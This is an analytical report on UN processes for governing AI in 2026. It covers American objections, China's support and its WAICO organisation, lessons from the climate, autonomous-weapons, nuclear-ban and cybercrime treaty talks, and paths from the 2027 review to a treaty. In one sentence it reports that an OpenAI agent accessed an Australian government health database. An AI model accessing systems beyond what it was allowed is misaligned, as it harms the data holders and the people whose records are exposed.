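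The argument is stronger when framed as "drift," Kratsios's word. A body that begins by publishing reports can end up supplying the definitions and tests that regulators around the world adopt. American companies would then have to meet those tests abroad, even though no American official had agreed to them. The worry about expanding mandates has some basis, since the ITU has moved from telegraph cables to AI benchmarks. A recorded no vote also makes a UN text weaker evidence of customary law.

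The Assembly appointed the experts despite the US vote against it, and they published their first report less than five months later. If other governments adopt the Panel's terms, American companies will face those terms in foreign markets whether or not the US government helped to shape them.

The same problem weakens the point about authoritarian influence. The concern is reasonable in the General Assembly, where democracies cannot count on a majority. But a country that keeps its distance gives the governments it distrusts more influence. The United States is also close to Russia on one point, since neither wants a body above the state to make the rules. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that states should decide at national level how people control AI, and that talks should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚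 and 谭, 2026).

"Competence" can mean legal authority or expertise. The American case is weak on legal authority, because the Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any matter. The Dialogue's agenda also includes human rights, one of the core missions that Lovelace named. France made a similar argument about security when it convened the Council. It argued that advanced AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical agents easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit.

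The argument that the Panel lacks expertise is stronger. Few of its members have worked on the newest models, and the UN has no laboratory to test them. The American government could do more than any other government to reduce this weakness, because its testing centre already has agreements with leading developers.

The fear of stifling innovation applies to a future treaty, since a yearly report and a two-day meeting cannot slow anyone down. If a single global rule were mistaken, every country would share the mistake, whereas countries with different rules can compare results. The Panel found that few AI rules have evidence behind them, which supports caution about a global rule.

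Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* replies that the existing patchwork of rules can itself create or worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce that harm. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish a break-in on its own territory, but it has no authority over how an American company tests its agents in the United States. Letting countries experiment with different rules works less well when one country's failures harm another.

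Some of the companies that Washington wants to protect also asked for rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the Council to find ways to verify what models can do, set common standards for testing them, and agree that AI must not build biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could lose control of the future. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that governments could not leave it to such companies to prevent disaster. The companies' support does not show what regulation would cost the whole industry, because large developers can afford safety tests that might ruin a small competitor.

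### Washington's alternatives

American domestic policy suggests that the administration accepts some oversight as long as it is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

On 29 September, six days after the Council meeting, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

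The Accord is good evidence that Washington prefers promises from companies to obligations between states. It also weakens the broadest version of the innovation argument, because the administration evidently thinks developers can be audited and still stay ahead. But other governments have no say in what the auditors check and no remedy if a company stops cooperating.

The United States does make AI agreements with other states, but it chooses its partners and limits the commitments. In June it led 34 other countries in a joint statement supporting growth through AI. The statement came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding.

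The United States even reached an understanding with China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The United States therefore objects to the UN as the forum and to rules with a global reach, but not to every commitment between governments.

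### China's support for the UN

China has supported the UN bodies throughout. After the February vote, its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. On 31 July, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said China would consult others through the "broad platform" of the United Nations (China Daily, 2026).

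Fu set out the position more fully at the Security Council in September. According to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, he called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a greater voice for developing countries. He wanted governments to coordinate their rules and technical standards and soon reach broad consensus on a global framework. He also said humans must keep the final decision over military AI.

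Much of the speech was about trade. Fu said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides. He named no one, but American export restrictions and Pax Silica are the obvious targets.

China's emphasis on capacity-building wins it support in the Group of 77. It also suits Chinese developers, because a ministry that trains its staff on free Chinese models may later buy Chinese chips and services. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which participants thought China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

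So far this support has required little of Beijing. None of the UN's AI bodies can bind China, and China could hold up any framework that needed consensus. In Xinhua's account, Fu asked states to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not offer to open Chinese developers to inspection. The extent of China's support will not be clear until states discuss a text that would constrain Chinese companies.

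### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue ended. The agreement is a treaty, but its purpose is to create an organisation, not to regulate AI.

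The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July. By November the total was 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

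Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African members. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Their complaint about commitments is fairer. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists aims general enough to fit in almost any UN text, such as widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems.

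WAICO could supplement the UN or compete with it, depending on what it does once it is running. António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN has many unfunded plans for training and computing power, so Chinese money and expertise could meet a real need. China's foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

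But the agreement also gives WAICO the aim of promoting global governance of AI, which is the Dialogue's subject. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and has no staff of its own, while WAICO will have a headquarters. If China paid for training through WAICO and gave nothing to the proposed Global Fund for AI, poorer countries would have a practical reason to send their officials to Shanghai first. WAICO's 38 members could also agree on positions there and take them to the General Assembly as a bloc.

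For now, the competition is mostly potential. China announced in November that it was the first country to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry still spoke of preparing the organisation and making it operational (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

Several governments have avoided choosing between the American and Chinese projects. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Georgia, which had supported the EU's statement on the Panel in February, signed it two weeks later. Participants in the discussion with Tanner and colleagues feared that the two projects together would make people see AI governance as a contest between two camps. The overlap in membership suggests that many states would resist that view, and the UN is the obvious place for them to deal with both powers at once.

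### What a UN text could cover

The Panel's figures for 2025, which give the United States and China about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, put an upper limit on what a binding text could cover directly:

| States that ratify | Largest possible share of that computing power |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| All except China | 85% |
| All except the United States | 25% |
| All except both | 10% |

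The table is only a rough guide to influence. American companies sell their models almost everywhere, so governments that ratified an agreement could set conditions for using those models on their own territory. They could not see how a company trains a model in Texas or what it does with the model before release, when some of the worst accidents could happen. States have sometimes made useful treaties without the most powerful countries, but this is harder for frontier AI than for most subjects because computing power is so concentrated.

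Judging by their positions so far, China would be most likely to support a UN text on frontier AI if it were general and based on consensus, and the United States would probably oppose even that. The February vote showed that the United States cannot stop the Assembly from acting and that its allies will not necessarily follow it. Even if a treaty on frontier models won an equally large majority, three quarters of the computing power would remain outside it.

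Other subjects depend less on Washington. States could agree without the United States on training for regulators or on protecting children, although they would lack its money and its companies' cooperation. A non-binding text could also build on what the Americans already accept, for example by including a request that each government publish what it learns from its own developers' audits.

Incident reporting may be the most promising subject, because the United States and China have already agreed to talk to each other about it. In July, Tanner and colleagues' participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open model. Two months later, the two governments agreed on their incident channel. If they publish the definitions and reporting format they use, other states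 could adopt them at the UN without asking either power to accept a new authority.

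## Earlier UN processes that did or did not produce a treaty

The states that most want a treaty are often not the ones whose behaviour it would change, and governments have dealt with this problem in different ways. They negotiated by consensus on climate change and kept the United States in. Negotiations on autonomous weapons also required consensus, which let a few states hold up the talks for 13 years. A majority went ahead on nuclear weapons without the countries that have them. The cybercrime talks were opened by a narrow majority, which then had to bargain with its opponents.

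### Climate change: a treaty in 17 months

The UN General Assembly took up climate change in 1988 at Malta's request. That year two UN agencies founded the IPCC, which finished its first report in 1990. According to a guide on the website of Brazil's science ministry, MCTIC, the IPCC confirmed the threat and called for a global treaty. The Scientific Panel on AI is not allowed to call for a treaty.

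On 21 December 1990 the Assembly created a committee, open to all its members, to negotiate a climate convention. It acted without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990). The committee was supposed to finish before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Most delegations hoped the first session would produce a preliminary draft, but after nearly two weeks they had agreed only on procedure, as *Climate convention negotiations face difficulties, but 1992 target feasible, chairman says* reported.

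The committee adopted the text by consensus on 9 May 1992, less than four weeks before the summit. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* records that 154 states and one regional organisation had signed by the end of the summit. The treaty came into force on 21 March 1994, and almost every country has since joined.

Scientific evidence explains why states began negotiating a climate treaty better than it explains what they agreed. Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, write in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that the evidence may have motivated the talks, but that negotiators soon turned to economic growth, finance and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. European governments wanted binding targets and dates for cutting carbon dioxide. The United States refused, largely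 because of the projected cost to its economy. Both sides had the same IPCC report, so more science would probably not have settled the argument.

Scientific advice and diplomacy also overlapped. Robert Reinstein, the chief American negotiator, chaired the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change during the talks. He describes this in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews former American diplomats.

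The need for consensus gave Reinstein a strong position. At the Nairobi session in September 1991, he spoke for 45 minutes and put square brackets, which mark wording that a state has not accepted, around everything in the draft that the United States opposed. He told the other delegations that coal produced 60% of American electricity and that his country would not abandon its reserves. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*, the committee sought a text that a broad majority could support and avoided specific policies that might limit participation. The final text gave developed countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade.

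But the United States had influence beyond its veto. Reinstein calculated that six countries produced more than half of the world's emissions, and he met the other five one by one to find out what they could accept. If the committee had voted for binding targets, the United States could have stayed out. Something close to this happened with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for developed countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it had been the fourth country to ratify the weaker convention.

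Some governments also found it convenient to let the United States object for them. Stephanie Kinney, another American official in the talks, says Norway could publicly support targets because it knew the United States would block them. The number of states that call for a strict rule is therefore a poor guide to how many would accept one, and this also applies to calls for binding AI rules while the United States is certain to refuse.

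Reinstein thought the United States could not arrive at the final talks "entirely empty handed", so he got the White House to approve $75 million. Of this, $50 million went to a fund for environmental projects and $25 million to studies of individual countries' emissions. Developing countries' demands for AI training and computing power may require a similar offer.

Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI, partly because governments can check the evidence on it more easily. An observatory in Hawaii has measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1957, and any government can repeat the measurement, whereas much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to companies. Climate change also developed slowly enough for states to adopt a vague framework first and argue about details later. This approach had already worked for the ozone layer, where a general treaty in 1985 led to a protocol in 1987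 with fixed dates for phasing out harmful chemicals, but even two years is a long time for frontier AI.

An AI agreement should be easier to reach in one respect, because the United States and China alone have most of the known computing power for advanced AI, whereas Reinstein needed six countries to cover half of the world's emissions.

### Autonomous weapons: 13 years of consensus

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further decision by a person. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members agreed in 2013 to begin these talks. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 members can block one.

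The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a treaty on autonomous weapons agreed there would start with the support of the main military powers. For 13 years these states discussed definitions, human control and existing law without authorising anyone to write a treaty. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles.

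The convention's members held a review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The same article puts the number of states that wanted new law at more than 100. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a slightly lower number halfway through the conference. Both counts are equal to about three quarters of the number of states in the convention.

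Russia still objected after an all-night session on 21 November, so the UN conference on autonomous weapons accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might contain no legal obligations. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

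Headlines differed on whether this was progress. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), published on the site of a law professor in Lausanne, emphasises that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban. But for the first time, the members have told their experts to develop rules by a set date. The decision is a small step forward, because any member, including Russia, can still block the result in 2028, as it could in 2026. The Secretary-General's call for a finished treaty by the end of 2026 has failed.

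Countries can agree on a weapons ban even when they decide by consensus. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Few military planners thought they needed these lasers, and the weapon was easy to describe. Autonomous weapons promise much larger advantages and are harder to describe, because a software update can make a supervised weapon autonomous. Frontier AI resembles autonomous weapons more closely than it resembles blinding lasers.

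States frustrated with talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. They did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. On autonomous weapons, states could also turn to the General Assembly, which passed a resolution calling for more consultations in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. They have not yet used that majority to open treaty talks, presumably because many of them still want the main military powers to take part.

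The comparison between autonomous weapons and civilian AI fails mainly because the rules would bind different parties. Governments buy and use autonomous weapons, so a state that accepts limits gives up some of its own military power. A duty to test commercial models applies to companies, and a government can accept it without revealing what its army does. The difference is smaller for frontier models, which also have military uses.

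The decision rule also differs, because the General Assembly can open talks on civilian AI by majority vote. The 13 years of talks in Geneva therefore show the risk of adopting a veto rule, but they don't show that every UN negotiation will go the same way.

### Nuclear weapons: a majority goes ahead

By 2016 the UN's main forum for disarmament treaties, which also works by consensus, had not produced a treaty for 20 years. Governments that wanted a ban on nuclear weapons took the subject to the General Assembly, where they had enough votes to act without consensus.

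The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began with a UN working group that could discuss disarmament but not negotiate. In August 2016 the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend talks on a ban. The General Assembly authorized the talks on 23 December in Resolution 71/258, by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained.

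The Global Dialogue cannot negotiate either. Unlike the Dialogue, though, the working group could vote on a recommendation and send it to the Assembly over the objections of 22 states.

The conference met in New York for one week in March 2017 and a little over three weeks in June and July. It worked under the Assembly's rules, so no single delegation could block the text. On 7 July it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The treaty bans developing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

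None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nearly all of the United States' NATO allies stayed away too, and the Netherlands, which attended, cast the only vote against the treaty. On the day of its adoption, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join.

Their absence is one reason the negotiations went so fast. The remaining governments already agreed on a ban, and they could postpone some of the hardest questions. For example, the treaty requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its weapons under international verification, but leaves the choice of a verifying authority for later. Negotiators could not have postponed that choice if they had needed to satisfy the United States and Russia.

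More than 70 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Most had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty changed little about what they do. No state has dismantled a warhead because of it. Campaigners for the ban, led by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, answer that a prohibition works gradually, by making the weapons less acceptable to voters, banks and allied governments. They may yet be right, but this would take decades.

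A similar treaty on AI could have more practical effect. A country can refuse to let a company sell an untested model to its hospitals, whereas a country without nuclear weapons cannot set conditions on an American missile. If 120 countries refused such sales under one treaty, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, at least for the models they sell, even if their own governments did not join.

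The nuclear case was also easier because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, so the negotiators did not need a definition that would still apply to the next generation of products.

### Cybercrime: a contested start and a long bargain

Russia started the cybercrime talks against Western opposition. On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft a convention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). China and India voted in favour, while the United States, Japan and every member of the European Union voted against. The supporters cast 57% of the votes, excluding abstentions, but made up 41% of the UN's membership.

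The opponents already had a treaty they liked. In 2001, the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, had opened a cybercrime convention to countries from other regions. The convention had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

The opponents also argued that the vote came too early, because a UN expert group was still considering whether the world needed another treaty. The Indian news site Udayavani quotes the American delegate as saying that it was wrong to make a political decision before the experts had given their advice. Governments could easily make the same argument about AI and ask to wait for the Scientific Panel's next report, and they could do so indefinitely because the Panel reports every year.

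#### The fight over the voting rule

The committee was due to hold its first meeting in August 2020, but after the pandemic began, the meeting was moved to May 2021. The committee elected a chair from Algeria but could not agree on the rules for its work. The Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, says Russia wanted to run the process through New York so that decisions could be made by majority vote. Two weeks after the meeting, Russia took its own draft of the rules straight to the General Assembly.

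The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* describes the debate over how the negotiating committee would make decisions. Russia's delegate stressed that under the Assembly's normal rules no single delegation could block the committee. Brazil proposed raising the threshold for substantive decisions to a two-thirds majority, with votes allowed only after the chair had declared that every effort at consensus had failed. China and Cuba opposed the change, the European Union and the United States supported it, and it passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions.

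The two-thirds threshold gave both sides a reason to bargain. If the same states had voted the same way as in 2019, Russia's side would have had 57% of the vote, enough to pass any article by simple majority but not by two thirds. The 60 opponents could therefore block a text they strongly opposed, but no single one of them could stop the talks.

The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021) gave the committee negotiating a cybercrime treaty at least six sessions of ten days each, with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime as secretariat. The committee began these sessions in 2022 and agreed on a text in August 2024. The United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024) reports that the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024.

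According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, Russia wanted a treaty that covered political offences such as discrediting the authorities, but it got a much narrower convention on hacking and fraud. The Russian government plans to ratify the convention only with reservations.

#### Who has signed

States began signing the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. By December 2026 it had 96 signatures and three of the 40 ratifications it needs to come into force, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. The United States has not signed.

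Comparing the 2019 vote with the signatures in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* gives a surprising result:

| Vote on the mandate in 2019 | States | Signed by the end of September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| Against | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Abstained | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Did not vote | 21 | 5 | 24% |

States that voted against starting the talks have signed the convention almost as often as those that voted in favor. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia are among the opponents that later signed. A divided vote at the start evidently does not rule out broad support at the end, as long as the opponents keep taking part in the talks and can shape the text. But the convention will not enter into force until 37 more states ratify it.

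Russia and China are trying to widen the UN Cybercrime Convention through a supplementary protocol, which states will discuss in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes both countries' proposals. China would make it a crime to use AI to spread false information intentionally. Russia would add the criminal use of AI to a long list that also includes extremism and offences about history. New Zealand replies that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations, and Britain wants proof that the convention and other existing treaties leave a gap.

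Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies to crimes committed with AI, because its wording does not depend on a particular technology. Their objection to new offences is persuasive, especially for a vague offence such as spreading false information, which a government could use against its critics. The proposals could also lead to a binding UN text that covers AI, written by police and justice officials, before any state has proposed a general AI treaty.

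Cybercrime is an easier subject for a treaty than frontier AI. Every country has victims and wants evidence from abroad, so a government that joins gets help in return for its own. The convention requires states to punish criminals, whom no government openly defends. An AI treaty would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies, which their home governments see as a source of national power. The cybercrime negotiators could also borrow from the Council of Europe's convention, which police had used for about two decades. Nobody has comparable experience with international rules for frontier models.

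### Speed, voting rules and participation

The table measures time from the decision that authorised a text, leaving out earlier years of discussion:

| Process | Decision rule | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Consensus in practice | 21 December 1990 | 9 May 1992 (17 months) | 21 March 1994 (3 years 3 months) | None |
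| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | 21 November 2026 | Text due within two years | None yet | None in the talks |
| Nuclear ban | Majority vote | 23 December 2016 | 7 July 2017 (6½ months) | 22 January 2021 (4 years 1 month) | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Cybercrime convention | Two thirds if consensus fails | 27 December 2019 | 24 December 2024 (5 years) | Not in force, with 3 of 40 ratifications | United States has not signed |

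Voting sped up the nuclear ban treaty but not the cybercrime convention. The climate committee needed consensus, yet it finished in about a third of the time the cybercrime convention took, helped by a coming summit where heads of government expected something to sign. The nuclear negotiations were easier because the states that disagreed did not attend. The cybercrime committee had neither a summit to prepare for nor the absence of opponents, and the pandemic delayed it by most of a year.

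Majority voting matters most when states decide whether to open talks. Without a vote, opponents could have stopped both the nuclear and the cybercrime talks from opening. On autonomous weapons, where members cannot vote, it took 13 years just to get permission to draft a text.

A majority cannot make the outvoted states join a treaty. The nuclear ban is the clearest example, and the same thing happened at the ITU in 2012, when the United States and its allies refused to sign the revised telecommunications treaty. Consensus brings such states in, but they demand concessions in return. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention because the text did not oblige it to cut its emissions.

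One possible compromise, based on the cybercrime talks, is for a simple majority to open negotiations and a two-thirds majority to decide on the text. This protects a large minority, such as the 60 states that opposed the cybercrime mandate in 2019. It would protect the United States much less on AI. Only Paraguay voted with the United States in the February 2026 vote on the Scientific Panel, and two votes out of 119 cannot block a text under a two-thirds rule. A threshold high enough for the United States to block a text alone would in effect require consensus.

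Negotiators could instead protect the treaty's purpose through the conditions for its entry into force. The treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 countries, so it could take effect without any nuclear-armed state. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The General Assembly adopted it by vote in 1996, after India had blocked consensus in Geneva. Several of the 44 countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it is still not in force after 30 years.

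To come into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States because the developed countries that ratified it had produced enough of those emissions. The same formula would not work for AI computing power, because countries other than the United States have only about a quarter of it. Any threshold above that share would give the United States a veto, and any threshold below it would allow the treaty to come into force with most frontier AI outside it.

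## The 2027 review and the routes from it to a treaty

States have not decided to negotiate a treaty on AI, and voting rules and ratification conditions matter only once they do. Their next scheduled opportunity to decide this is the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Resolution 79/325 links the UN's AI bodies to that review in two paragraphs. Paragraph 8 is a request for governments to agree on priorities for AI governance as an input to the review, and under paragraph 12 they can use the review to decide the future of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

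### What governments have to agree on

Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priority areas for international AI governance. Their job is harder than that of López and Tammsaar, the first Dialogue's co-chairs, who could write their summary without getting governments to agree.

The resolution does not define a common understanding, set a voting rule or give a date. Since the subject is "priority areas", the most likely result is a list of topics with a few sentences on each. Governments could agree, for example, that sharing AI incident reports across borders is a priority, but a promise to share them would go beyond what paragraph 8 asks for. The co-chairs will probably seek consensus, so a single delegation could hold up the text.

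Even a list of topics could affect later talks. If incident reporting were on the list, a state proposing a treaty on it could point out that every government had already called the subject a priority. A topic left off would be harder to revive. That gives supporters of safety rules reason to worry, because safety had no area of its own in the first co-chairs' summary. Paragraph 8 also describes the common understandings as an input to "further discussions", so governments can use them after the review is over.

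The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the new Assembly session opens in mid-September, about 19 weeks later. The first co-chairs took two months to publish their summary. If the next co-chairs take as long, governments will have about ten weeks to consider it before the session opens. The co-chairs can give governments more time by consulting them before May. The Assembly's president appointed the co-chairs on 16 October 2026, almost 11 months before the session opens.

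The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) argues that these consultations will set a precedent for what the Dialogue can become. It also quotes the first co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Paragraph 8 asks governments to agree on those priorities. Some governments will also want to read the paragraph narrowly. Participants at the United Nations Foundation's meeting of diplomats in February 2026 heard strong warnings against "mandate drift".

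### Renewing the Panel and the Dialogue

Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue, which is weaker than an expiry date. The Dialogue meets every year under paragraph 5, with no end date, and the Panel's members serve until February 2029. If the Assembly made no decision, both bodies could probably continue, although the resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027.

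A government that wanted to close the two bodies would therefore have to win a vote. The United States would have little chance of winning if states voted as they did on the Panel's members in February 2026. Their funding is a greater weakness, because both bodies depend on donations and borrowed staff, and giving them a share of the regular UN budget would need a two-thirds majority.

The review is also an obvious time to change what the bodies may do. States could let the Panel recommend policies, lengthen the Dialogue beyond two days, or give governments a separate track that adopts recommendations, as the Group of 77 proposed in 2025. But if supporters of a treaty put renewal and a negotiating mandate into the same resolution, governments that only want to keep the Panel may ask them to drop the mandate. Supporters would avoid having to trade the mandate for renewal if they put the two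 in separate resolutions.

### The new co-chairs and the next Secretary-General

The new co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of roughly 50,000 people. Jihoon Cha, who was South Korea's ambassador in February 2026, co-hosted the United Nations Foundation's meeting that month, where participants wanted the Dialogue to produce concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". The government information service of Saint Kitts and Nevis has stressed international cooperation on ethical frameworks for AI that benefit every country, including small island states. Both positions are compatible with either a treaty or a non-binding text.

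The pairing has some practical value. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit and belongs to the G20, so its diplomats can follow the British plan for a G20 agreement. Saint Kitts and Nevis, like many countries, will use AI models built elsewhere.

António Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor when it held its tenth straw poll, an informal secret ballot, on 30 November. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. According to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each had eight votes in favour.

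The candidates have approached AI quite differently:

- **Rebeca Grynspan**, who heads the UN's trade and development body, wants the UN to use data and AI to anticipate crises, according to UNRIC.
- **Rafael Grossi**, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has called AI "in and by itself neutral". Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* complains that he has offered relatively little on how to govern it.
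- **Michelle Bachelet**, a former president of Chile, led the work on a 2021 report when she was the UN's human rights chief. It recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and suspending the sale and use of high-risk systems.
- **María Fernanda Espinosa**, a former president of the General Assembly, thinks the world is reacting too slowly to AI and wants faster talks on rules, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported in November.

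The account of Bachelet's record comes from *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the choice of Secretary-General is critical for AI governance. The next Secretary-General will inherit Guterres's child safety pledge and his proposed Global Fund for AI. He or she can commission reports, bring governments together and suggest compromises, but cannot give states a negotiating mandate. The selection process probably discourages ambition on AI, because a candidate who campaigned for a binding AI treaty would risk an American veto.

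### What would have to happen before talks could begin

Neither common understandings nor a renewed Dialogue would start treaty negotiations. For that, states would still have to take several steps:

1. One or more governments draft a resolution that names a negotiating body and sets its scope, voting rule and deadline.
2. They look for co-sponsors in several regions and revise the draft in informal consultations.
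3. UN staff estimate the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee examines it.
4. The Assembly adopts the resolution, by consensus or by vote, and approves the money.
5. The new body elects a chair and settles whatever rules the resolution left open.
6. Governments submit proposals, and the chair combines them into a first negotiating text.

Any of the 193 members could take the first step without waiting for the review. Resolution 79/325 does not stop the Assembly from creating another body with a different remit.

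Austria and Eswatini made the clearest requests for binding rules in Geneva, so they would be natural sponsors of a treaty, and together they would show support in two regions. Spain and Costa Rica ran the talks on Resolution 79/325, so they know each delegation's limits. The Group of 77 has the most votes, but it has put capacity-building first and would probably want a promise of help in the text. China has called for a global framework under the UN, but a Chinese proposal would make it easier for Washington to present the treaty as a rival's attempt to control American companies. Similarly, Russia's sponsorship was one reason Western governments were suspicious of the cybercrime talks.

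Suppose the Assembly adopted a mandate in December 2027, which would be quick after a review that starts in September. Earlier UN processes suggest when a text might be ready:

| Process used as a guide | Time from mandate to text | An AI text would be ready in |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | 17 months | May 2029 |
| Tax convention, if it meets its deadline | About 3 years | Late 2030 |
| Cybercrime convention | 5 years | December 2032 |

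Ratification would add to that. According to the German political foundation KAS, experts from Europe, Canada and Latin America repeatedly raised the concern that AI is moving faster than multilateral talks. They saw the first Dialogue as a step toward later rounds, but meeting once a year does little to help the talks keep up.

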